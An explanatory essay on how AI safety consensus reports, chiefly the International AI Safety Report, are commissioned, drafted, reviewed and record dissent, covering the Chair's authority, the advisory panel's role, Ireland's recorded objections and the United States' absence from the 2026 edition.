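# How AI safety consensus documents are drafted and how they record dissent

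## What a consensus document is and how one is made

A consensus document is a text that a group of experts or governments publishes as its shared view of a subject. Governments commission these documents when they must decide on matters that their own officials cannot judge and the research is too extensive or too divided for them to read directly. The best-known examples are from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has assessed climate research since 1988, but the practice is older. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) traces it to the UN's specialised agencies of the late 1940s and to the UN committee on atomic radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955 to assess nuclear risks without any power to regulate them.

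The UK government published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out in May 2025, and its successor in July 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that same month. The natural comparisons are open statements, which are short texts that people sign, and the IPCC's assessments.

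The people named in a consensus document rarely all accept everything in it, though the word "consensus" suggests they do. How much of the document they all accept depends on the procedure used to produce it.

### The stages of drafting

The work starts with a mandate, in which a government, a group of governments or an institution asks for the document and sets its subject, deadline and limits. The mandate for the International AI Safety Report came from the countries that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit. The United Kingdom, as host, then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to deliver the report (UK government, 2025).

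A committee's mandate can exclude a disputed question before drafting begins. Velasco and colleagues point out that the atomic radiation committee may assess the sources and effects of radiation but not the economic impacts or the benefits of nuclear technology. Its members therefore never have to agree on whether nuclear power is worth having. Later decisions about scope have the same effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. As a result, a contributor who considers bias the most serious harm AI causes today has no statement about it in that edition to object to.

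The writers are chosen next. A Chair leads the drafting and, in some procedures, makes the final decision on the text. Lead writers draft and revise the document under the Chair or a committee, while a secretariat organises the work, collects comments and coordinates edits. There is often also a body of advisers, such as the International AI Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate to advise the Chair. The figures that publishers advertise tend to count writers and advisers together. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues mention a writing team of over 100 experts, which includes the Panel, but when they describe the process, they say the team that writes the report has over 30 members.

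The writers then produce a first draft, usually by dividing the chapters among specialists and setting a date after which they consider no new evidence. Later stages rarely undo this draft's influence, because reviewers and other contributors react to its wording, order and choice of what to mention, and any text they have no time to challenge stays in.

In the comment rounds that follow, the organisers send the draft out, collect objections and revise. Bodies that write technical standards have the most formal version. WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a list of terms for people who work on international standards, lists the stages as a proposal, a working draft, a committee draft, a draft standard and a final draft. Reports on AI safety go through fewer stages. Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to subject specialists, then a consolidated draft to the Panel, a group of senior advisers, and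 reviewers from industry and civil society. A comment round is a government review when the commenters are states or their nominees and cannot stop publication.

After the last round, the Chair, a committee, or government delegations settle the final wording. If delegations decide, they must agree to each sentence, which is called line-by-line approval.

Publication comes last, usually with a list of contributors and a disclaimer, but the text is not always final. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes its 2025 text as a living document, still open to researchers' views. A Chair may also add a note in their own name. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, included one on test results for OpenAI's model o3, which the company had shared after the writing period closed on 5 December 2024. He labelled it a Chair's note and wrote part of it in the first person, so that readers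 can tell it from the 96 experts' text.

### Commenting, amending and blocking

Contributors to a consensus document may have quite different powers over it, and readers cannot tell from a list of their names who had which powers.

Commenting on a draft means telling the writers what is wrong with it. The writers have to read the comment, but they need not act on it. Bengio and colleagues say that the team considers feedback and incorporates it "where appropriate", a common wording that lets the team judge what is appropriate.

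The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures for the first edition, gives the Chair the final say on wording.

Blocking means keeping a sentence, or the whole document, from appearing. Government delegations can do this to the IPCC's Summaries for Policymakers, the short versions that ministers and their staff read. Velasco and colleagues count 195 governments in that approval process.

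In practice, the power to block a sentence also gives a delegate some power to amend it, because they can offer to let it through if the writers replace "will" with "could". A commenter can only put pressure on the writers by going public or withdrawing their name.

Voting rules affect who can change a document and who can block it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an Advisory Council that could amend the language of the UN panel's report, with each amendment needing the approval of two-thirds of the council's members. The council would approve the final report by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds vote if not. In a council of 30 with everyone voting, twenty members could rewrite a sentence, while any eleven could block an amendment or hold up the final report.

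In standards bodies, an objection can carry more weight than a comment without being a veto. Under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a member who votes against a text must give reasons and, if possible, propose wording or action that would resolve the objection. Only negative votes on membership and officers are exempt. This gives the drafters a request they can act on.

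### Consensus, unanimity and majority

Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, reproduces a definition from a guide by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Consensus is general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group among those concerned, reached through a process that seeks to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note in the entry, consensus "need not imply unanimity".

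The qualifiers determine which objections prevent consensus. Opposition has to be sustained, so a participant who objects in one round and drops the objection in the next has not broken the consensus. It also has to concern something substantial and come from an important part of the concerned interests. This last condition requires a judgement about the objector as much as about the objection.

If a panel of 30 splits 16 to 14 in favor of a sentence, a simple majority carries it, but there is plainly no consensus. If the panel splits 28 to 2, the vote is not unanimous but satisfies every ordinary majority rule. Whether there is consensus then depends on whether the two still object after discussion, whether the sentence is central or incidental, and whether they are the only members who work on the subject. Someone has to judge this, commonly the Chair, and that person has an influence that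 no tally of votes would show.

Definitions also differ in how strict they are about the process. Electropedia's requires the parties to *seek* to reconcile their arguments, whereas under ISO/IEC procedures, consensus requires substantial objections to be resolved. If drafters discuss an objection at length and then overrule it, the process might meet Electropedia's definition but not the ISO/IEC one.

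The AI safety documents mostly use "consensus" more loosely than either. The disclaimer of the UN panel's report describes a "broad consensus among its members" without giving a threshold for "broad", and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Under the UK government's 2024 procedures, the Chair and Secretariat work towards consensus among the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, and the Chair decides where they do not reach it. These procedures therefore allow a report to be published without consensus on every passage.

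*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports a high level of expert agreement on which questions deserve research. Experts can agree on this more easily than on the answers. For example, two researchers who hold opposite views on how dangerous AI agents are can both want better tests of them.

### Disagreement in the field and dissent

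Velasco and colleagues observe that there is no scientific consensus yet on what AI is and what impact it can have. A document on AI safety will therefore report a good deal of disagreement among researchers, even if its contributors all agree on its text. Dissent, as distinct from this disagreement in the field, is a contributor's disagreement with the text itself.

Experts disagree, for example, about loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. People on both sides can accept this description, so they can reach consensus on what they disagree about.

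Dissent would begin if a contributor told the Chair that the passage gave one camp too much weight and the Chair left it unchanged. The interim report in the same series, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has a page headed "Differing views" that records actual dissent. The page comes after the conclusion and the Chair's own note, well away from the chapters that set out the field's disputes.

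The 2024 procedures have separate rules for disagreement in the field and disagreement within the Panel. Writers must say where experts agree, and must acknowledge where and why the wider expert community does not. Panel members who still hold differing views after seeing a near-final version may have those views noted in a footnote or an appendix. In everyday usage, "dissent" can mean either kind of disagreement. The UK government said on its web page for the report that it highlights areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent", where "dissent" most naturally means disagreement in the field. A reader who took it to mean disagreement within the Panel would expect to learn which contributors had objected to what.

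### Where dissent can end up

An objection that outlasts the comment rounds does not always stay visible. Recorded dissent is dissent that a reader can see in the published document or in its official record, and only some of the possible outcomes qualify:

- A range or hedge in the text: the writers widen an estimate or insert "some experts think", and the objector lets the sentence pass.
- A passage on uncertainties: the point survives as an open question, without the name of the person who raised it.
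- A footnote: the objection stands next to the sentence it concerns, with or without a name.
- A minority statement: a signed or attributed text, printed with the document, in which a participant says where they disagree.
- A general disclaimer: one sentence to the effect that contributors need not agree with everything, which leaves open who disagrees with what.
- A refused signature: the United States, Canada and Australia, for instance, rejected the final text of an agricultural assessment on which over 400 experts had worked from 2005 to 2008.
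- A resignation: the participant leaves, and outsiders learn the reason only if somebody makes it public.
- Silence: the writers cut the disputed point, and unless the body releases its drafts and comments nobody outside can know that it was ever there.

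## How the International AI Safety Report is written and reviewed

The Chair of the International AI Safety Report decides its final text. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the draft, and the UK government supplies most of the staff, but no state approves the wording. Most of this arrangement dates from the summit that commissioned the report.

### The commission

On 2 November 2023, a day after the countries at Bletchley Park issued a joint declaration on AI risks, the UK government published a short statement on the next steps, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks*. In it, the UK said that the 29 countries and the European Union represented at the meeting had agreed to support a report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The UK would set up the secretariat, and leading academics would write the report with advice from a panel of countries'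 representatives.

The statement also limited the writers to summarising existing research and identifying priorities for further research, without recommending any policy or regulation. They were to publish before the next summit. The governments promised to support the work but did not promise to accept its findings, and the statement includes no step at which they would approve them.

The organisers modelled the report partly on the IPCC but did not adopt its line-by-line approval. Bengio describes the IPCC as the inspiration for the project in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the 1 February 2024 press release that introduced the Expert Advisory Panel, says that best practice in bodies such as the IPCC inspired the report's guiding principles.

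The Bletchley statement asked for a narrow report on frontier models, but the interim report of May 2024 covered "general-purpose" AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition to frontier risks, which is closer to the original commission. He explains in the foreword that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the work of the UN's scientific panel.

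### The rules of February 2024

The government published 33 numbered paragraphs of "principles and procedures" along with the press release. Paragraph 16 gives the Chair ultimate responsibility for the report, and paragraph 17 gives the Chair final authority over the writing group's membership and the report's scope and content, "including wording in the final version".

Under the UK government's rules, the Chair also appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and runs the Panel's meetings (paragraphs 18, 19 and 24). The same person therefore picks the authors, presides while the Panel criticises their draft, and decides what to do about the criticism.

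The principles are supposed to guide these choices. Contributors should hold a range of views, and the report should weigh evidence impartially, acknowledge its limits and stay neutral on policy. Because the field moves fast, writers may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed. The rules do not specify who would step in if a Chair ignored a principle. They give the Panel and the writers no vote to overrule the Chair, and they include no procedure for replacing one.

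Giving one person this much authority has practical advantages. The interim report came out fifteen weeks after the rules were published, and some thirty delegations with vetoes probably could not have agreed on a text in that time. The arrangement also gives critics a named person to hold responsible.

The objection is that the Chair has a public position on some of the questions the report treats as open. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A reader who finds that view alarmist might reasonably ask how much it shaped the report. To find out, they would need to see what the writers proposed and what the Chair changed.

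Under paragraph 24, the Panel should meet at least twice during each report's development. Two meetings cannot cover a long report sentence by sentence. If all 32 members spoke at a two-hour meeting, each would have less than four minutes, so most detailed criticism must reach the writers through the secretariat (paragraph 28).

The secretariat also advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers and on how to make the report suitable for policymakers (paragraphs 27 and 30). Its staff have no authority over the content, but they handle the comments before the people with that authority see them. For the 2026 edition, nine of the 14 named staff worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other five at Mila, the Quebec AI institute with which Bengio is affiliated.

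### The writers and advisers of the 2026 edition

The contributor pages by Bengio and colleagues divide the writers of the 2026 edition into four ranks below the Chair:

- two lead writers, Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria;
- three chapter leads, the same number as the report has chapters;
- four core writers;
- a writing group of 24, drawn mostly from universities, think tanks and research organisations.

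This makes 33 people, none of whom lists a leading AI developer as their affiliation. The pages do not explain what each rank does. According to the University of Cambridge, one member of the writing group, PhD student Tiancheng Hu, co-wrote the section on current AI capabilities. Members may therefore be responsible for only one section, and being listed does not show that they had a say in the other chapters.

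Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann were advisers to the Chair during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and consultants after that. The 24 senior advisers included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Under the 2024 rules, senior advisers give the writers direction and support, and in 2026 they also reviewed the consolidated draft.

Author lists don't show these differences clearly. The copy of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) in an online research archive lists 92 authors. This is also the total for the Chair, his two advisers, the 33 writers, the 24 senior advisers and the 32 places on the Panel, so the list very probably includes the government nominees, whose role was to comment. The report's publicity mentions "over 100" experts, which presumably counts some of the outside reviewers too.

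### The review of the draft

The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists 18 companies among its outside reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists about 30 civil society organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the African Centre for Technology Studies, and about 70 individuals as "informal reviewers".

Companies have a good reason to be on this list, since they know things about their own systems that outsiders do not. They also have an interest in how the report describes the risks of their products. Paragraph 7 of the 2024 rules calls for transparency about contributors' interests. The contributor pages of the 2026 edition list affiliations but no declarations of interest, and they do not show which company commented on which chapter.

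SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace all appear as civil society reviewers, and each also had a member of staff among the writers. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the staff who commented may have been different people from those who wrote. Even so, the number of organisations overstates how many independent readers the draft had.

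Some reviewers came through national governments. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) names Bronwyn Fox as the country's representative on the Panel for that edition. It also names Australia's temporary AI expert group and three outside organisations as civil society and industry contributors.

The length of the review rounds appears to be unpublished. The 2024 rules don't set one, and Bengio and colleagues describe the order of the stages without giving dates. The known dates allow only rough upper limits. Writing for the January 2025 edition closed on 5 December 2024, and the report was published on 29 January, less than eight weeks later, with Christmas in between. Planning for the 2026 edition ended in July 2025, and the report came out on 3 February 2026. If the main drafting began when planning ended, writing and all the review rounds took about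 seven months.

The comments seem to have stayed private. Paragraph 3 of the rules says the process should be "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality. But none of the 33 paragraphs requires anyone to publish drafts, comments or replies to comments, and Bengio and colleagues mention no such record in their account of the process. Outsiders can therefore learn that OpenAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute both reviewed the 2026 draft, but not what changes either asked for or whether those changes were made.

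### What government review means here

Governments choose the members of the Panel, which advises Bengio. The July 2025 list includes professors from Brazil, China and India; Canada's chief science adviser; the chief science adviser of a New Zealand ministry; civil servants from Kenya, Switzerland and Türkiye; and Sony's chief technology officer, whom Japan nominated. Some members can speak for a ministry, but others are academics whose comments need not reflect any official position.

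The same list also includes sharing and promoting the report's findings in members' own countries, so the people who check the draft also help publicise it. This may encourage governments to take the report seriously, but it may also make members reluctant to criticise a document they will soon have to present.

The 2026 edition describes the Panel's contribution as "technical feedback only" and adds that neither the report nor the Panel endorses any particular policy. On this description, a nominee can tell the writers that they have misread a study, but has no standing to object to a correct passage because it will embarrass a minister. A determined official could often present a political objection as a technical one, for instance by questioning the quality of the evidence. Because the comments are private, outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

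A nominee's comments can change the text. In *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK government's press release for the interim report, the Chinese nominee Yi Zeng says he is glad that his major suggestions were included, from the beginning to the final version. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government web page that accompanied the next edition, states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That is hard to reconcile with Yi Zeng's account, and the same page says that the Chair and writers considered feedback from industry and used it where needed. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that no company or government could decide the content.

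The case of the United States shows how little power a state has over the text. In July 2025 the American member of the Panel was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, but not the United States. When the report came out, Bengio said the US had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Its reasons are not public. It may have objected to the content, or the refusal may have been part of a wider retreat from international agreements. The report still appeared in time for the summit in India.

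The government could comment on the report and keep its name off the list, whereas line-by-line approval would have let it hold up any sentence it disliked.

Describing the report as "backed" or "supported" does not mean that a government has agreed to its findings. The press release for the interim report opens by describing the research as "supported by over 30 nations". The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) more precisely describes the report as backed by a Panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

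The forewords are the one place where ministers can write what they like. The 2026 edition has forewords by Bengio, by the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, and by India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Vaishnaw calls fair access to computing power and data "essential". The writers could not have taken that position because the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

The UK has more contact with the process than any other government. It commissioned the report, chose the first Chair and has its own nominee on the Panel, and the 2026 edition is Crown copyright. It also hosts the larger part of the secretariat, which gives British officials contact with the staff who handle everyone else's comments. These ties do not give them control over the wording.

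### Whether the 2024 rules still apply

The government wrote the rules for one report in two versions. Paragraph 14 calls for a review and update before any further report, and paragraph 15 limits the provisions below it to the two versions of the first report. These include the Chair's final authority, the minimum of two Panel meetings, the secretariat's duties, and the right of Panel members to have differing views noted. Read literally, these provisions lapsed when the January 2025 edition came out.

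The Chair and the Panel agreed principles and procedures that cover only the interim report and the January edition, and the Chair and writers developed both under those rules. It is much less clear which rules govern the 2026 edition. The government's web page for the rules and the Panel that advises Bengio was last updated on 4 July 2025, as planning for the new edition was ending. The only change logged since the page was first published is a new list of Panel members. No revised rules appear to be public. Unpublished ones may exist, or the team may have kept using the old rules.

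Some features of the 2026 edition suggest continuity. Bengio and colleagues give the Chair ultimate responsibility and say that he oversaw the report "from beginning to end", the wording used in paragraph 16. The secretariat, the senior advisers and the Panel also remained.

The 2024 rules gave the Chair authority over the content, but the 2026 edition says that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" under his leadership. This may only be a friendlier description of the same arrangement, or it may mean that the writers now decide together and the Chair no longer has the final say. Without published rules, a reader cannot know whose view would prevail if the lead writers and the Chair disagreed about, say, how likely a loss of control is.

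### Timetable and key updates

The summits have set the report's deadlines. The interim version came out on 17 May 2024, days before the summit in Seoul, after what Bengio described as six months of work. The rules scheduled the second version for the last quarter of 2024, but it came out in late January 2025, shortly before the summit in Paris. The 2026 edition came out in the same month as the summit in India. A fixed date gives the Chair a reason to close a discussion even if the participants haven't finished.

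The interim report also served as a kind of public draft. The organisers planned to take evidence from industry, civil society and the wider AI community only after publishing it, for use in the full version. Companies and campaigners could therefore respond to a complete text eight months before the next version. No published interim version served this purpose for the 2026 edition, and the consolidated draft went to reviewers the organisers had selected.

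A yearly report can quickly go out of date, as Bengio's late note on OpenAI's o3 model showed. His team's longer-term solution was the Key Update, a short report on one part of the subject. *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release on PR Newswire, says the field is changing too quickly for a single annual report. The first update came out in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk.

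The second update followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 writers, compared with 33 for the full edition. The Chair, the Panel and nearly all the senior advisers were the same, and the Panel again gave only technical feedback. But the acknowledgements list only three outside people for comments and support, and no companies or civil society groups as reviewers.

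The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) names four Australian organisations as civil society and industry contributors, but the update itself does not credit them. They may have commented anyway, or officials may have reused a list from the full report, whose reviewers include all four.

If the update's own list is complete, the team worked faster by having fewer outsiders check the text. This may be reasonable for a short document on a single theme, since other experts can check its claims again before the next full edition. For example, the update's finding that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks reappears in the February 2026 report, which went through the larger review. But any government official who acted on the update in December was relying on a text that fewer people had checked.

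The updates do not remove the delay entirely. The first came out nine months after the January 2025 edition, and the second update and the 2026 edition both followed within about four months.

### The next edition

No third edition seems to have been publicly announced as of early October 2026. The arrangements on record are temporary. The UK government said in 2025 that it had agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settled on "a suitable long-term international home", and that Bengio would continue as Chair for that year. He also chaired the 2026 edition. The government has since withdrawn its own page for the 2025 report and moved the series to a separate website, but the UK institute was still providing most of the secretariat in February 2026.

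The UN's new scientific panel makes the question of a permanent home for the International AI Safety Report more pressing. Bengio now co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and it released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its scope is much wider than the Safety Report's and, according to Xinhua, includes human rights, the economy and the environment, some of which the Safety Report had just dropped from its 2026 edition. For now, the two series divide the subject between them. But governments may eventually ask whether they need two assessments with overlapping leadership and, if they keep both, who should write the rules for the older one.

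## How the International AI Safety Report records disagreement

The International AI Safety Report describes disputes among researchers in its chapters. Under the 2024 rules, a member of the Expert Advisory Panel could also have an objection to the text noted in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's nominee did in the interim report of May 2024. The later editions have no section for such objections. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the United States dropped off the list of countries behind the report, which may also have been a form of dissent.

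### What the rules require

Under paragraph 8 of the UK government's rules, writers should report "where and why" disagreement exists in the field and present the debate objectively. To explain why, they have to identify the assumption or piece of evidence that divides the two sides, not just report that opinions differ. Under paragraph 10, they should also acknowledge the limits of the evidence they cite. Both paragraphs are among the principles, which come before the clause restricting the procedures to the first report, so on a literal reading they did not lapse with the procedures.

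Paragraphs 31 to 33, headed "Dispute management", cover dissent within the Panel. The offer of a printed note comes last, after the search for consensus and the Chair's decision.

A note of dissent tells readers that somebody disagreed, but it cannot reopen the question. The rules do not specify who writes the note, how long it may be or whether the Chair may edit it. The Chair also has the final say on the report's content. If the Chair and a member disagreed over a harshly worded note, the Chair could cite that authority and the member could cite the rule that provides for notes.

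Only Panel members have the right to a note of disagreement. The 75 contributors to the interim report were the Chair, 32 Panel members, 16 writers and 26 senior advisers, so the 42 writers and advisers did not have this right. In the January 2025 edition, 62 of 96 contributors did not have it. Under paragraph 20, writers and senior advisers take "shared credit" for the report, so the list of contributors would not show whether a writer had disagreed with a chapter.

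The restriction makes some sense if the note is meant to make up for governments' lack of a veto, since writers can influence the text directly. But the writers know best what the drafts contained and which studies the team left out, so readers could learn more about the evidence from a writer's note than from one by an official who read a near-final version.

### Ireland's entries in the interim report

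The "Differing views" page of Bengio's interim report gives a short account of the dispute procedure, then two numbered entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder.

In the first entry, Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the text describes the future of AI as open, but he thought its language could give the impression that humanity's outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, and that this impression could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

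In the second entry, Seoighe asked that future editions assess how generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes. He also wanted them to cover the range of regulation that could reduce the risks, and the role of human rights assessments before anyone builds or deploys a system. He called the lack of material on these assessments a significant omission.

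Neither entry disputes a finding, and Seoighe did not name a passage he thought false or a study he thought the writers had misread. His complaint about tone applies to the whole report, so a reader cannot use it to correct any particular chapter. The entries are worded like minutes ("Noted concern that"), which suggests that somebody condensed what he had said or written.

Seoighe's point about tone may have had some effect. The interim report's executive summary already stated that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. The January 2025 edition goes further. Its key findings include a warning that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and a heading that begins "AI does not happen to us". This is close to what Seoighe had asked for, though the edition does not credit him.

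The series later moved away from his request on scope. The 2026 edition leaves human rights and fairness to other assessments, such as the UN scientific panel's, though its sections on influence and manipulation and on human autonomy cover a little of what he had in mind.

Bengio, the Chair, had more success with his requests for the next edition. In his note, printed just before Seoighe's entries, he said he wanted more detail on the environment and on the global "AI divide". The section on environmental risks then grew from about one page in the interim report to about eleven in January 2025. As Chair, he could make sure the writers followed his suggestions, which a Panel member could not do.

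Seoighe was the only one of the 32 Panel members with an entry, but the other 31 were not necessarily content. Some had probably got the changes they wanted, as the Chinese nominee Yi Zeng said he had. Others may have thought their objections too small to print or worried that readers would mistake a personal view for their government's position. Seoighe was still Ireland's nominee in the January 2025 edition, after his note had appeared.

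### The editions without a printed note

Neither full edition lists a "Differing views" section in its contents. In the January 2025 edition, a list of acronyms, a glossary, a citation guide and the references follow the conclusion. The 2026 edition has the same sequence without the acronyms. Neither edition's front matter contains objections by named Panel members. However, Paragraph 33 also allows objections in footnotes, which a contents list would not show.

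The January 2025 edition has no dissent appendix, which is fairly good evidence that no member asked for one. The UK government states that the team followed the agreed principles and procedures for that edition, so the team presumably offered members the option. If none asked, any who disagreed with the text either used a footnote or left their objections unpublished.

The interim report explained that members had been able to have their views noted, but the 2025 edition's description of its own process doesn't mention this option. It is therefore unclear whether members were offered it and nobody accepted, or whether it was never offered.

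The absence of dissenting notes is weaker evidence of agreement in 2026. On a literal reading of the rules, members' right to a note had lapsed, and Bengio and colleagues' account of the review does not mention it. A member of the Panel who disagreed with the final text may have had no agreed way of recording this in the report.

### Disputes, ranges and evidence gaps in the text

Readers learn far more about disagreement in the field. This disagreement was prominent enough in the interim report that Computer Weekly made it the focus of an article, *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, which noted the lack of agreement on what AI can already do and how it might develop.

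The report's simplest way of recording disagreement is to contrast the views of "some experts" with those of others. On loss of control, the interim report's executive summary says only that experts disagree about how plausible it is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. The January 2025 summary reports that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and some think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe.

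The later version is more useful because the third group could support precautions without believing that the danger is probable. But the summary doesn't give the size of each group, so "some" could mean a handful of researchers or half the field.

The report's record of disagreement also depends on whose views it mentions. In the 2025 summary of labour market risks, Bengio and colleagues report that many economists expect new jobs to offset job losses partly or even completely, but they mention no economists who expect otherwise. In the 2026 summary, they write that economists disagree. Some expect the losses to be offset, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The economists may have changed their minds, or the 2026 summary may describe the same debate more fully. The 2026 version is closer to the standard in paragraph 8.

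The International AI Safety Report sometimes also gives the reason for a dispute. The interim report attributes different views of the risks to different expectations about what society will do to limit them, how well this will work, and how fast capabilities will advance. Two experts may therefore agree about what a system can do but disagree about the danger, because only one of them trusts governments and companies to respond in time.

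Every section of the 2026 edition has a passage on evidence gaps, which describes missing knowledge without attributing a view to anyone. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues also warn that the evidence is uneven. It is robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but for risks that may come with future capabilities it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

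The International AI Safety Report's summary of biological and chemical risks shows how a sentence can hide a disagreement. According to the summary, AI systems can provide information about making weapons, but it remains hard to assess how much material barriers still hold back people who want them. One contributor might believe that these barriers make AI's help almost irrelevant, and another that AI removes the most important of them. Both could accept the sentence. A reader learns that the question is open, but not that the two contributors would give opposite answers.

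In its reference lists, the interim report puts an asterisk beside any source that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half of its authors affiliated with one. The writers could therefore cite companies' research on their own products while letting sceptical readers discount it.

### The pace of progress in three editions

All three editions cover the question of how fast AI capabilities will advance, and the wording changed each time.

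In the highlights of the interim report's executive summary, some experts consider a slowdown in AI progress "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". A longer passage explains that developers had made most of their recent progress by scaling, which means training models with more data and computing power. The experts were split over whether scaling and refining existing techniques would be enough for rapid progress, or whether researchers would first need new breakthroughs.

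Instead of describing the camps of experts, the key findings of Bengio's January 2025 edition give a range, with further advances possibly being "anything from slow to extremely rapid". The experts' disagreement moved to the executive summary, which again gives the reason for it. By then companies were also trying inference scaling, in which a trained model uses more computing power to work on a given problem, and this gave the experts a new reason to disagree.

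A symbol beside that key finding refers the reader to the Chair's note on OpenAI's o3 model. In it, Bengio writes that the test results are evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate". The main text leaves the pace open, but his note leans towards faster progress. The report has no corresponding note from a contributor who expected slower progress.

The 2026 executive summary no longer attributes views on the pace of progress to experts. Bengio and colleagues write that it is "plausible" that progress between now and 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Bottlenecks in data or energy could slow it, they write, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. They add that current trends are consistent with continued improvement, and they say in the introduction that most experts expect this. This majority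 view does not settle the older dispute over pace, because AI could keep improving at almost any rate.

The chapter is more specific than in earlier editions. It contains four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. The edition also includes forecasts that the writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. A government can plan for a scenario more easily than for the opinion of "some experts", and it can check later which scenario came closest.

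A range of plausible outcomes does not show whether experts disagree. Ten experts who all think a plateau and an acceleration equally likely would produce the same range as a group in which five are confident of a plateau and five of an acceleration. In the first case nobody knows, and a policymaker can do little except prepare for both outcomes. In the second, half of the experts are wrong, and it would be worth asking both sides for their reasons and checking their earlier predictions. The interim report's highlights showed that opinion was split, but a reader of the 2026 summary could easily conclude that the experts were merely unsure.

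### The general disclaimer

Every edition has a general disclaimer in its front matter. The interim report and the January 2025 edition state that the text "does not represent" what the Chair, the supporting governments or any single writer or adviser thinks. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues changes this to "does not necessarily represent", and the 2026 edition keeps the new wording.

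The earlier version cannot be literally true, because each report contains many statements that its contributors plainly believe, such as that AI systems sometimes produce falsehoods. The added word corrects this by allowing that any contributor may agree with all of the text, some of it or, in principle, very little.

The disclaimer would apply equally whether every contributor accepted the whole report or a third of them rejected a chapter. It would cover both a writer who wanted to soften an adjective in the section on cyberattacks and a senior adviser who thought the section on loss of control should not exist, and a reader would have no way to learn of either objection. It also covers the Chair, although the sentence after it gives him ultimate responsibility for the report.

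Such disclaimers are common, and the UN panel's report has a similar one. They make it easier to recruit contributors. Without one, a careful academic or civil servant might refuse to be listed, or might insist on approving every sentence, which would give each contributor something close to a veto. The disclaimer is a problem only when readers have nothing more specific to go with it, and readers of the interim report also had Seoighe's entries.

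A second general statement is slightly more informative because it confirms that the contributors do disagree. In the interim report and the January 2025 edition, they write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and ways of reducing them. In the 2026 introduction, Bengio and colleagues say only that contributors "differ on some points", and no longer concede that any of the differences are major. None of these statements identifies the disputed questions, and they concern opinions about AI, which a contributor could hold while accepting every word of the report.

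### The missing United States

The January 2025 edition lists 30 countries on the Panel, including the United States, whose nominee was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. The November 2025 update also gives the number as 30 and refers readers to the membership of the Panel for the 2026 report. The 2026 edition, published ten weeks later, lists 29 countries, the same ones as in January 2025 without the United States.

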